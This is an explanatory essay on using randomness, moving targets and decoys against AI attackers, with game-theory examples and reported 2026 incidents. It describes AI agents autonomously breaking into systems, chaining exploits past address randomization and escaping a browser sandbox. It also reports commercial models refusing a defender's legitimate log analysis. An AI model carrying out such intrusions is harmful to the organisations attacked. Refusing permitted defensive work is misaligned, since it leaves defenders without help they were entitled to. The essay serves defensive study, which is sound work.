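# Can weaker defenders stay secure against more capable AI attackers through unpredictability?

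## What the question means and what the attackers can now do

Defenders can make a computer system unpredictable by arranging it so that an attacker cannot know in advance where its parts are, how they behave, or which of them are real. For example, an operating system can load programs at random places in memory, a network can change its addresses every hour, and an administrator can scatter fake passwords among the real ones. None of this requires the defender to be cleverer than the attacker, which makes the idea appealing to anyone facing AI systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than people can fix them.

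Suppose a hospital runs a patient database on software it bought and does not fully understand. Its attacker is an AI attacker, a language model with tools that plans and carries out an intrusion over many steps with little or no human direction. The attacker is better than the hospital's two administrators at nearly everything that matters in an intrusion, and the capability gap is how much better it is. The hospital's one advantage is that it knows the current state of its own system, which the attacker at first does not. It can randomize that state, and do so again when it suspects the attacker has learned it. The question is how much this advantage protects the hospital, and whether that protection holds up as the capability gap widens.

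### Three different gaps

"Capability gap" covers three things, and an argument about unpredictability that holds for one of them can fail for another.

The attacker may know about flaws that the defender does not. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, models a service with at least one such flaw. The defender draws a random key and runs a version of the service transformed by that key. Legitimate requests get the same answers as before. The flaw remains, but an attack written for the original service now does something harmless, typically causing a crash, unless the attacker has worked out enough about the key to rebuild the attack around it. This defense only works against attacks that depend on whatever the defender randomized. Randomizing a web server's memory layout, for example, does nothing against SQL injection, in which the attacker slips a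 database command into an ordinary web form.

The attacker may also be faster and cheaper to run. Speed matters because an attacker has to probe the system, construct an exploit and finish launching it before the defender redraws the key, or the work is wasted. If a hospital redraws its key every night, an intruder who needs a week will run out of time, but one who needs three hours can finish between changes.

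Finally, the attacker may be good at predicting what the defender will do. Suppose the hospital can inspect one of its ten servers each night. If the administrators choose by habit, a good enough predictor learns the habit and avoids the server that is next. If they roll a fair ten-sided die and nobody leaks the result, an attacker on one server has a one-in-ten chance of being on the inspected one, however well it predicts. Game theorists call a rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy. A more capable attacker may still have a large advantage once the inspection starts, since an intruder who hides well can stay on the inspected server undetected.

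### Secrets, moving targets and decoys

Entropy is the attacker's uncertainty about a secret, measured in bits. A secret with N bits of entropy has 2^N equally likely possibilities. A four-digit PIN has about 13 bits. In the simplest version of the model by Evans and colleagues, an attacker who has learned nothing and must guess the whole key has a 1 in 2^N chance of being right.

Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reported that Microsoft's researchers measured one AI-assisted campaign at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. At that rate, an attacker would try every value of a 16-bit secret in under 23 minutes, but a 40-bit secret would take more than 700 years. Making the attacker a thousand times faster offsets only about ten bits of the secret's length, so raw speed helps little against a long secret. This arithmetic assumes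 that each wrong guess rules out only the value tried, which no longer holds if probes leak part of the key.

Moving target defense means changing a system's addresses, layout, software or configuration at random so that what an attacker has learned stops being true. A company might give its database a new random address every hour, so that a map of the network stolen at noon is out of date by one o'clock. But the company's own website still has to find the database, so an attacker who controls the website can find it too. Choosing a new random configuration while the system is running is called re-randomization.

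Decoys instead expose intruders who interact with them. A honeypot is a fake machine or service with no legitimate users, such as a fake payroll server. Employees have no reason to connect to it, so any connection is suspicious. Honeytokens apply the same idea on a smaller scale. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as fake credentials or keys whose later use identifies the attacker. For example, an administrator can leave a worthless cloud password in a configuration file. If somebody tries it, the administrator learns that an intruder has read the file, without needing to know how the intruder got in.

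One objection is that all of this is security through obscurity, which has a deservedly bad reputation. The standard test is Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. Under this principle, designers assume that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. Moving an administrator's login page to an odd web address fails the test because the protection lasts only until a scanner or a former employee finds the page, and nobody can predict how long that will take. A random 128-bit key passes because an attacker who has the manual and the source code still faces 2^128 possibilities. The defender can calculate how much protection such a secret gives and can replace it after a leak.

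Decoys do not fit easily with Kerckhoffs's principle. An attacker may well know that a company plants fake passwords, and then the only secret left is which ones are fake. That secret depends on how convincing the fakes are. If they have a telltale format, the attacker can pick them all out, however many there are. An attacker who has been told that decoys may be present, or taught the signs of them, is therefore a much harder test of a decoy than one who has not.

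### Where the ideas came from

Decoys are the older practice. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, investigated a 75-cent accounting error and found an intruder. Stoll then wrote bogus files about a missile-defense project, long enough to keep the intruder on the telephone line while engineers traced the call.

The idea of randomizing software came from biology. In 1997, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues argued that identical computers resemble a field planted with a single crop, where one disease can kill everything, and proposed making each machine slightly different. Evans and colleagues credit them with the idea of automatically generating program variants to disrupt exploits. The PaX project added memory address randomization to Linux in 2000, and Windows added it in 2007. Another early system, RISE, scrambled a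 program's instructions with random bytes as it loaded and unscrambled each one just before running it. Code injected by an attacker had never been scrambled, so the unscrambling step turned it into gibberish.

These defenses were static, meaning they randomized once and kept the result for as long as the program ran. From about 2009, US federal research planners promoted moving defenses, which keep changing, as a separate research program. Evans and colleagues concluded early on that the benefits were often much smaller than one would expect, for reasons unrelated to AI.

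### What the attackers of 2026 can do

The clearest measurement of the gap in knowledge comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the new model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a batch of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, all since patched. When asked to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same exercise and got partway on 29 more.

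That test supplied the flaws and measured only the skill of exploiting them. Mythos Preview is also good at finding them. It found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this bug and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. At the time of writing, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the team had found were still unpatched, so the situation Evans and colleagues modeled existed thousands of times over.

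Some of the model's Linux exploits got past the kernel's randomized memory layout, the most common form of randomization. But Carlini and colleagues report that the model could not build a working exploit for a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart.

Those results come from laboratories, but the gap in speed and cost has also shown up in real intrusions, above all through ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands. ARTEX has no language model of its own, and attackers mostly plug in cheap Chinese ones, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). A developer released it in July 2026, and by late August both criminals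 and spies were using it, Roh and colleagues note. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies had already spread widely. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

In one set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people. In another campaign, a group aligned with the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and through it reached more than 2,250 customer organizations. According to Microsoft's October report, quoted by Greig (2026) in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, the group in several cases went from first targeting an organization to privileged access in under three hours. Any re-randomization schedule should be judged against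 that time. Most of the targeting failed, according to the same report.

It is less clear how autonomous the campaign was. The security firm Huntress examined its own records of the ConnectWise attack. Its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes scripted tools steered by a human operator, which the firm considers consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent. On that evidence, "little or no human direction" describes the campaign only loosely.

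The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, fits better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack run "end to end" by an autonomous agent system. The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing pipeline to run code on one machine. The agents then took control of the underlying node, collected cloud credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with public models. At the time of publication, it did not yet know which language model the agents used.

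In this case, the attacker was the unpredictable one. Its agents worked from a swarm of short-lived machines, its command servers kept moving between public services, and investigators had to separate real damage from decoy activity. Both attackers and defenders can use moving targets and decoys. Hugging Face also used AI in its defense. Automated triage raised the alarm, and language models analyzed more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a job the company would have expected to take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open model on its own hardware.

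That episode illustrates a wider complaint that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports this view from Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Anthropic's researchers expect the balance to tip toward defenders in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". Martin also reports that when models from four leading companies reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. Honeytokens in the form of planted credentials should catch attackers that do this.

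There is less evidence about the gap in prediction. The closest example in the FBI alert is that ARTEX agents, once inside a network, listed which Windows machines lacked a particular brand of security sensor. The agents were looking up choices the defender had already made, and none of these cases shows an attacker predicting a choice in advance.

### Faster and cheaper, but not yet new

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarizes the NCSC's November 24 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. They were quicker, more exhaustive and cheaper than attacks by people working without AI, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the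 NCSC warned that future frameworks might prioritize stealth. The FBI finds the noise less reassuring, because an intrusion that finishes within hours leaves defenders little time to act on an alert.

If the NCSC is right, most organizations hit in the autumn of 2026 needed patches and better passwords more than randomness. Shuffling addresses does not protect an unguarded key that an agent can find in minutes. But the finding covers only attacks launched by November, largely with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and it does not establish the limits of what the strongest models can do.

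A week later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test closer to that ceiling. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke through in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. On the same day the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose title had a different tone from that of its earlier post.

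## The case that random choice limits even the strongest attacker

The most hopeful view of unpredictability builds on the hospital's ten-sided die, whose result no attacker can predict. A defender who chooses by a secret roll can work out in advance the most that any attacker can gain on average.

### The minimax guarantee

Matching pennies is the simplest game that shows this. Two players each put down a penny, heads or tails up, at the same moment. If the pennies match, the first player takes both, and if they differ, the second player does. A player with any habit loses money to an opponent who spots it. But a player who tosses the penny and leaves it as it lands wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, even a machine that has recorded every previous round.

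In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a guarantee like this exists in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and each side has finitely many options. Game theorists call such games zero-sum, and the result is the minimax theorem. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* states it for a defender and an attacker. The defender picks a mixed strategy x, the attacker picks a mixed strategy y, and U(x, y) is the attacker's average gain:

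min over x of max over y of U(x, y) = max over y of min over x of U(x, y)

On the left side of the equation, the defender commits to a mix and the attacker picks the best reply. On the right, the attacker commits first. The two sides are equal, so the defender loses nothing by going first, as long as it reveals only the probabilities and not the outcome of the draw.

Suppose one guard has to protect two sites, A worth 10 and B worth 5. An attacker who goes to the guarded site gets nothing, and one who goes to the other site takes everything there. If the guard always stays at A, the attacker goes to B and takes 5 every night. If the guard instead goes to A with probability p, an attacker who chooses A succeeds whenever the guard is at B, for an average gain of 10(1 − p). An attacker who chooses B gains 5p on average. Raising p makes A less attractive and B more so, and the guard does best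 where the two gains are equal. Solving 10(1 − p) = 5p gives p = 2/3, and the attacker's average gain is then 10/3 at either site.

| Guard's rule | Attacker's best target | Attacker's average gain per night |
|---|---|---|
| Always at B | A | 10 |
| Always at A | B | 5 |
| Fair coin | A | 5 |
| At A with probability 2/3 | Either | 10/3 |

Even if the attacker has watched the guard for years and understands the guard's mind better than the guard does, any plan it makes is still a way of choosing between A and B, and both yield 10/3. Flipping a fair coin would do no better for the guard than staying at A every night, so randomness helps this guard only when it has the right weights.

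The guard cannot push the attacker's average below 10/3 either, because an attacker who goes to A one night in three and to B the other two will average 10/3 wherever the guard stands. The defender should therefore expect a competent attacker to spend most nights at B, the less valuable site.

The guarantee covers only the attacker's average take. On any given night the attacker takes 0, 5 or 10, and if it goes to A ten nights in a row, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for a hospital, where one theft of patient records is enough to do the damage, than for a shop that loses stock every week and can reasonably plan around an average.

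Random choice removes the attacker's advantage in prediction, but not any advantage it has in a direct confrontation. The example assumes that the guard stops everyone who turns up at the guarded site. If a more capable attacker gets past the guard one time in five, the guard's best mix becomes three nights in four at A, and the ceiling on the attacker's expected gain rises from 3.33 to 4. If the guard stops only half of the attackers it meets, its best choice is to stay at A every night, so randomizing no longer helps, and the ceiling is 5. As the guard gets weaker still, the ceiling rises toward 10.

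### An attacker who knows the odds

The guard could publish the probabilities. Knowing that the guard is at A two nights in three doesn't help the attacker, because the guard chose those odds to make the attacker's expected gain the same at both sites. Only tonight's draw has to stay secret. The draw therefore serves as the key under Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

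Game theorists model this situation as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker sees it before choosing. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes a scheduler for airport police built on this model, because an attacker can watch patrols indefinitely before acting. The software looks for the patrol probabilities that do best against an attacker who already knows them.

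Being observed can even help the defender when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Pita and colleagues give an example in which the leader has two options, one of which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. If the leader plays that option, the follower's best reply leaves the leader with a payoff of 2. If the leader instead publicly commits to choosing between the options by a fair coin toss, the follower's best reply changes and the leader's average payoff is 3.5. Real patrols can benefit in a similar way, since an attacker who sees the odds may decide not to attack. In the airport calculations, once the police had two checkpoints to place, one of the two modeled types of attacker did best by not attacking.

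Attackers can also choose moves that the defender never put into the game, which is a separate problem.

### Does randomness ever beat a good decision?

Some people are suspicious of the idea that the best policy could involve leaving a decision to chance. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued in two blog posts that randomness in itself has no power. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in the comments on the second post.

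In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a lock with 160,000 combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it. A program that enters random combinations will open it after 160,000 tries on average, but Yudkowsky says it does better only because the first program is stupid. A program that goes through the combinations in order never repeats one, so it needs about 80,000 tries on average. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows why a random method beats some fixed method can use that knowledge to write a better fixed method.

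Yudkowsky's second post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), addresses a harder case, in which the standard proofs seem to show that randomizing helps. The algorithm answers a series of yes-or-no questions by polling n weighted experts. It picks the answer with more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(m + log2 n). A randomized version picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, those bounds are about 58 and 33. Lecture notes from Princeton University attribute the difference to questions where about half of the weight is on the wrong answer. On those questions, the original algorithm can err every time, while the randomized version errs only about half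 the time.

Yudkowsky accepts the proofs but objects to what people conclude from them. Both bounds cover the worst case, in which an adversary knows everything about the algorithm except its random numbers and chooses questions to make it fail. If the adversary also knows those numbers, the better bound no longer holds. Yudkowsky therefore predicts that the fixed rule will do better on ordinary problems, where no one is using knowledge of the algorithm against it. One commenter simulated the algorithm with independent experts and found that the randomized version did worse on average.

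Aaronson agrees with part of this. If you know how likely each input is, randomizing never helps, because an average over several strategies can't beat the best strategy among them. But in the worst case it provably can help. Suppose exactly a quarter of the bits in an n-bit string are ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and you have to find out which half. For any fixed order of checking, some string requires n/4 + 1 checks, which is 250,001 for a million bits. Checking bits at random finds a one after four tries on average, however long the string is.

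Yudkowsky replied that he did not dispute this. He only wanted people to replace "in the worst case" with an honest description of the assumed adversary, which can read all of your mind except the random part. The two still disagreed about ordinary programming. Yudkowsky thought programmers should work out what their environment is like and exploit it. Aaronson answered that they usually have only a vague idea of what inputs they'll get, and want their programs to work anyway.

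They agree, though, that randomness helps against an opponent who predicts you. Yudkowsky explicitly makes an exception for this case, writing that you should choose at random when you play rock-paper-scissors against somebody smarter who knows exactly how you choose. "Certainly entropy can act as an antidote to intelligence", he writes, though he adds that in practice you are "just screwed" against such an opponent. The description he wanted in place of "worst case" is fairly close to the AI attacker that a defender should plan for, so the dispute doesn't undermine the guard's mix.

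Yudkowsky has a point that randomizing throws away knowledge. Suppose the attacker goes to site A every night out of habit. A guard who notices can stay at A and lose nothing, while a guard who sticks to the mix goes on losing 10/3 a night. But adapting to habits is risky, because a patient attacker can visit A for a month to draw the guard there and then go to B. No attacker can exploit a guard who sticks to the mix.

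### People make bad dice

The guarantee holds only if the choices are random, and people are poor at making random choices. In the early 1950s D. W. Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine from telephone relays to play matching pennies against people. His 1956 paper on it, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents the machine as a step toward telephone equipment that could adjust to customers' changing needs.

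Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version. In a 1953 memo quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), Shannon explained that the machine looks for certain patterns in its opponent's play, remembers them and plays as if the opponent will follow them again. According to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, the model has eight states, which record whether the player won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they switched sides in between. If a player tends to switch after two losses in a row, the machine learns to predict it. Boing Boing found the game very difficult to beat, and Bailey, who wrote an online version, warns players that it is.

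A defender who tries to choose randomly by intuition can be predicted. Seventy years ago, a machine built from relays, with only eight states of memory, could beat people who chose this way.

In a 1987 laboratory experiment, Barry O'Neill had 25 pairs of people play a card game 105 times each. Each player had an ace, a two, a three and a joker. The correct mix is to play the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20%. As a group, the players came close to those proportions, which also seemed to support the theory.

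Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed the same data, looking at the order of the plays. They found strong serial correlation, meaning that a player's next card depended on earlier cards. Several players also showed statistically significant reactions to their opponents' past moves. Players did not get closer to minimax play with experience.

The right proportions don't protect the sites if the order is predictable. A guard who repeats the pattern A, A, B is at A exactly two nights in three, as the minimax mix requires, so an auditor who only counted the nights at each site would find nothing wrong. But an attacker who has learned the pattern takes 5 on each of the first two nights and 10 on the third. That averages 20/3 a night, which is twice what the random guard loses and more than a guard who never leaves A would lose.

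People also choose the wrong probabilities. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, had subjects in O'Neill's game state the mix they wanted to play, and their choices still did not match the minimax mix. So giving people a reliable source of randomness would solve only part of the problem.

Evidence from professional sport points the other way. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that professional soccer players' choices in penalty kicks were serially independent, and that their success rates were statistically the same whichever option they chose, as the theory predicts. *Nash at Wimbledon* reports that the roughly 150,000 serves it analyzed from women's professional tennis fit the theory far better than laboratory play, including O'Neill's data, and that the men's serves fit better still. Apparently people can learn to be unpredictable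 in a narrow task when they practice it for years and see the result of each attempt at once. A hospital administrator deciding which server to inspect gets no such practice. Most nights nothing happens, and nobody finds out whether an attacker predicted the choice.

### Letting a device choose

The obvious remedy is to let a computer calculate the weights and make the draw. Los Angeles International Airport has done this since August 2007 with ARMOR, a system described by Pita and colleagues. Before that, according to Security Management's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008), police often moved their vehicle checkpoints predictably from week to week. The police told Pita and colleagues that they had alternated checkpoints, so that one used one day would not be used the next. An attacker who knew this rule could find out which road would have no checkpoint by visiting the day before.

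ARMOR treats each time slot as a Stackelberg game. The police's options are all the ways of placing the available checkpoints or dog teams, and the attacker's options are the possible targets, plus not attacking. Each combination has one score for the police and another for the attacker, based on the damage the attacker could do and how likely the police are to catch someone given the amount of traffic. The scores also differ by type of attacker, since a smuggler and a well-financed terrorist want different things. Pita and colleagues' largest game had 784 options for the police and 8 for each type of attacker, and the software could solve games of that size with four types of attacker in under 80 seconds.

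The result is a probability for each possible deployment. In one illustration, two checkpoints have to cover three roads, A, B and C, and C matters little. The software might cover A and B with probability 70%, A and C with probability 15%, and B and C with probability 15%. It then draws one pair for the slot at random, according to these probabilities, and shows it to the officers.

In *Police behaving predictably*, Page (2009) asked Milind Tambe, the computer scientist who led the project, what would happen if terrorists got hold of the software. Tambe answered that even with all the inputs, predicting the schedule would be like predicting how 50 dice will land at once. That is true of a whole schedule, but an attacker only needs to know about one road on one morning. In the illustration, somebody with the software knows that road C is open 70% of the time. The better answer is that ARMOR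 already assumes the attacker knows this, and leaves C open that often because there is little there to attack.

It is harder to say how much safer ARMOR made the airport. Pita and colleagues compared its schedules with ones that gave every option the same probability. In one case with a single checkpoint, ARMOR's schedule scored −1.72 and the uniform one −2.112. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on a uniform one, scoring 1.37 against −1.47 on one Friday. These scores come from the same model that ARMOR optimizes, so ARMOR was certain to do at least as well, and the comparison could show only the size of the gap. It also left out the alternating schedule that the police had used.

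Pita and colleagues tracked how often the airport police used each of five checkpoints during the same shift over two weeks. Checkpoint 4 got none of the deployments in the first week and 14% in the second, but a fixed rotation would vary too. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport. Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment and that the schedule may not have caused the arrests. James Butts, who ran the police operations that used ARMOR, called the six-month trial very successful, according to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the researchers worked. But nobody measured how many attackers the random schedule stopped or deterred compared with the old one, and attacks on airports are so rare that doing so would have been very hard.

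ARMOR is therefore good evidence that an institution can adopt calculated randomness and keep using it. The claim that this randomness limits attackers still rests on the theorem. The theorem's number is also only as accurate as its inputs, and Butts told Page that the program depends on the assumptions built into it. However, when Pita and colleagues varied the assumed balance between two types of attacker from 10–90 to 90–10, the recommended probabilities barely changed.

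### Patterns that come back

Even when a device makes the choice, people sometimes need to override it. ARMOR lets officers force or forbid a checkpoint, for example when they have intelligence about a particular road. Each override changes the odds. If officers forbid checkpoint C in the three-road illustration, all the probability moves to A and B, and C is certain to be open. Pita and colleagues warn that frequent overrides can completely change the mix and defeat the guarantee. The software alerts officers when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, but it does not stop them.

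When people override a random schedule, an attacker who watches for long enough can learn the pattern in their overrides. If a supervisor always cancels the checkpoint that causes the worst Monday traffic, Monday's schedule has a pattern again, and the supervisor probably doesn't know it.

The officers also disliked the first version of the dog patrol schedule, which dictated their movements in detail, and preferred a looser one that left them room to respond to events. The change was sensible, but it meant that people made the finer choices again. An officer may walk the same loop through a terminal every time, even if the software picks the terminal at random.

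Computer defenders have similar habits, which can let an attacker evade a fair random draw without predicting it. For example, the hospital's software might draw a random server to inspect each night. If the result goes into a shared calendar at noon so that staff can plan around it, an intruder who can read the calendar has the whole afternoon to move. If administrators quietly redraw whenever the software picks the old scheduling server, because inspecting it takes hours, that server becomes the safest place to hide.

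### How much randomness it takes

A defender who randomizes every decision needs a steady supply of random bits. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) show in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that perfect play over n rounds of the game takes n random bits, one per round. If a player has only n(1 − γ) bits, where γ is the missing fraction, an opponent with unlimited computing power can gain at least γ per round on average, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1. With 60 bits for 100 rounds, γ is 0.4, so the opponent can expect to win at least 70 rounds and lose at most 30.

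The opponent does this by listing every sequence of moves that the player's random bits could produce. Each round, it bets on the move that most of the remaining sequences make, then crosses out the sequences that don't fit the actual move. If the sequences mostly agree, the opponent will probably win the round. If they split evenly, it wins nothing on average but crosses out half the list, so it learns one bit of the player's randomness. Budinich and Fortnow show that expected winnings plus bits learned come to at least 1 per round. The player has only n(1 − γ) random bits, so the opponent's expected winnings over n rounds are at least γn.

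This result is bad for a defender with little randomness, but the opponent would need an impossible amount of computing power. A player with 256 random bits has 2^256 possible sequences, too many for any real attacker to go through. The defender can therefore use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no feasible computation can tell apart from a truly random one. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

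Budinich and Fortnow study players who can only run programs whose running time grows as some fixed power of n, the number of rounds. They prove that if one-way functions exist, n^δ random bits are enough for nearly perfect play in long games, for any δ above zero. With δ = 1/2, for example, a million rounds would take about a thousand bits. They also prove that if one-way functions do not exist, players cannot save random bits in this way.

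For a weak defender, the most useful property of a cryptographic generator is that it runs quickly on an ordinary computer yet remains secure against opponents who use far more computing power than it took to run. Budinich and Fortnow also describe a method that needs an even shorter seed, which grows only with the logarithm of n, but the player with the short seed must run for longer than the opponent can. A hospital facing an AI attacker can't do that, so it should use a cryptographic generator.

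Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended these results from matching pennies to every repeated two-player zero-sum game, including the guard's. Against opponents with unlimited computing power, the randomness a player needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds, if the game requires mixing at all. Pseudorandomness removes that requirement when opponents are computationally bounded. If one-way functions do not exist, however, an efficient program can exploit any player whose randomness falls far enough behind the length of the game. The program uses the player's past moves to reconstruct the hidden random bits well enough to predict the next move, then plays the best reply. Hubáček and colleagues prove that the program's gain is non-negligible, but how large it can be is an open question.

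In games that are not zero-sum, players sometimes need only a fixed number of random bits, no matter how long they play. This requires an outcome that every player prefers to the worst the others could force on them, so that the threat of losing it keeps them all cooperating. A defender and an intruder seldom have such an outcome.

Decisions like patrols and inspections need very little randomness. Choosing one of ten servers each night takes about 3.3 bits, or some 1,200 bits a year, which any modern computer can produce in an instant. The source of the bits matters more. Many programming environments default to a generator called the Mersenne Twister, which is fast and passes most statistical tests for randomness, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's post rightly points out that it is not safe against an adversary. Anyone who sees 624 of its raw outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones.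 If a defender uses it to schedule inspections, an attacker may be able to work out the next one, even if the defender has set the probabilities perfectly.

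## The case that it only delays, and the case that delay is enough

Skeptics of unpredictability doubt that a real attacker will limit itself to the moves in the game the defender has solved. They accept the minimax theorem and agree that a hospital can generate all the random bits it needs.

### A site the guard has never heard of

The guard who protects site A, worth 10, and site B, worth 5, holds the attacker to an average of 10/3 a night by choosing between them at random in the right proportions. If there is also a site C, worth 10, that only the attacker knows about, the attacker will go there every night and take 10. Changing the odds or finding a better source of randomness won't reduce that loss, because the guard still only goes to A or B.

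If the guard learns about C, the best mix becomes half the nights at A, half at C and none at B. The attacker then averages 5 wherever it goes. So the defender loses 5 a night because it has only one guard for three sites, and when the guard doesn't know about C, it loses another 5 that no amount of randomness can recover.

The hospital's site C might be a test server that a contractor plugged in years ago and nobody recorded. The nightly draw picks fairly among the ten servers on the inventory, so this eleventh server is never inspected. If the administrators drew from every address on the network instead, they would eventually reach it. But that wouldn't help if the unknown weakness were a flaw in the inspection software.

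Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made the general argument in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called preventing all unauthorized use a "negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, you have to show that you anticipated every possible threat. They warned that focusing on particular mechanisms, especially those "logically impossible to defeat", may create false confidence in the system as a whole. They also questioned the value of counting the guesses an attack would take, since attackers in the 1970s often got in by finding flaws rather than trying combinations.

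One of Mythos Preview's exploits is a good modern example. To attack a file-sharing service in the FreeBSD operating system, the model needed a value that depended on the machine's identity number and start time. Guessing it could have taken 2^32 (about four billion) attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that the model instead queried a newer version of the same service, which discloses the machine's identity and approximate start time to anyone who asks. That left only a few guesses. A defender who counted 32 bits of protection would have calculated the number of possible values correctly, but the attacker didn't need to search them all.

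An attacker that is better at finding flaws has more moves like this. A guard who loses 10 every night will eventually learn about C, but by then a capable attacker may have found a site D. Skeptics therefore treat the guarantee as temporary and expect it to expire sooner as attackers improve.

### Friction and hard barriers

Skeptics also worry about defenses that only add friction, which makes an attack slower or more expensive but still possible. For example, if a defender changes network addresses every hour, an attacker can scan the network again after each change. A hard barrier blocks a class of attack no matter how much effort the attacker spends, as long as its assumptions hold. One example is a random 128-bit key, provided it doesn't leak.

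Friction used to provide strong protection because few people had the skill to overcome it. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026) argue that scarce expert attention, as well as good engineering, has protected software. Someone who could break into a browser had little reason to spend months on a regional hospital's printers, and IT departments relied on this. Boredom doesn't limit an AI agent, so its operator can aim it at everything, including those printers.

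In their April post on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues applied this to defense in depth. They expect models to get quickly through the steps that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible", so defenses that depend mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker". They think hard barriers remain important. Payer (2026) writes more bluntly in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that agents "render tedious mitigations useless". Anthropic's figures give some support to both. Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. One attack on the Linux kernel, which chained already public flaws, took under a day and cost under $2,000.

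Carlini and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers. One is W^X, a rule that a region of memory can be writable or executable but never both, which stops an attacker from writing code into memory and running it. The other is the kernel's randomized memory layout. It fits the definition even though some of Mythos Preview's exploits got past it, because an attacker who can write to memory without knowing where anything is gains little from patience. The attacker needs another flaw that reveals an address, and Mythos Preview repeatedly found one and chained the two together. So address randomization is a hard barrier only if nothing leaks an address, and a more capable attacker is better at finding leaks.

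Payer's "useless" is too strong for at least one case. Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layers of defense. The Ptaceks expect such layers to fall, because an agent facing a stack of sandboxes is just solving the same problem several times. A friend of theirs at a large vendor disagreed, expecting layers to keep exploits difficult. Later evidence somewhat favors the Ptaceks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox around Chrome's JavaScript engine in over half of 41 test environments.

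Sophos, a security company that sells protection against exploits, defends friction on different grounds, arguing that its whole purpose is to make exploits unreliable. This matters because an intruder may get only one attempt, and a failed exploit often crashes the target program, which can alert the defender. But unreliability is becoming easier to overcome. The publicly known exploits for one flaw in Chrome's engine worked only some of the time, but Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time.

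### The intruder's dilemma
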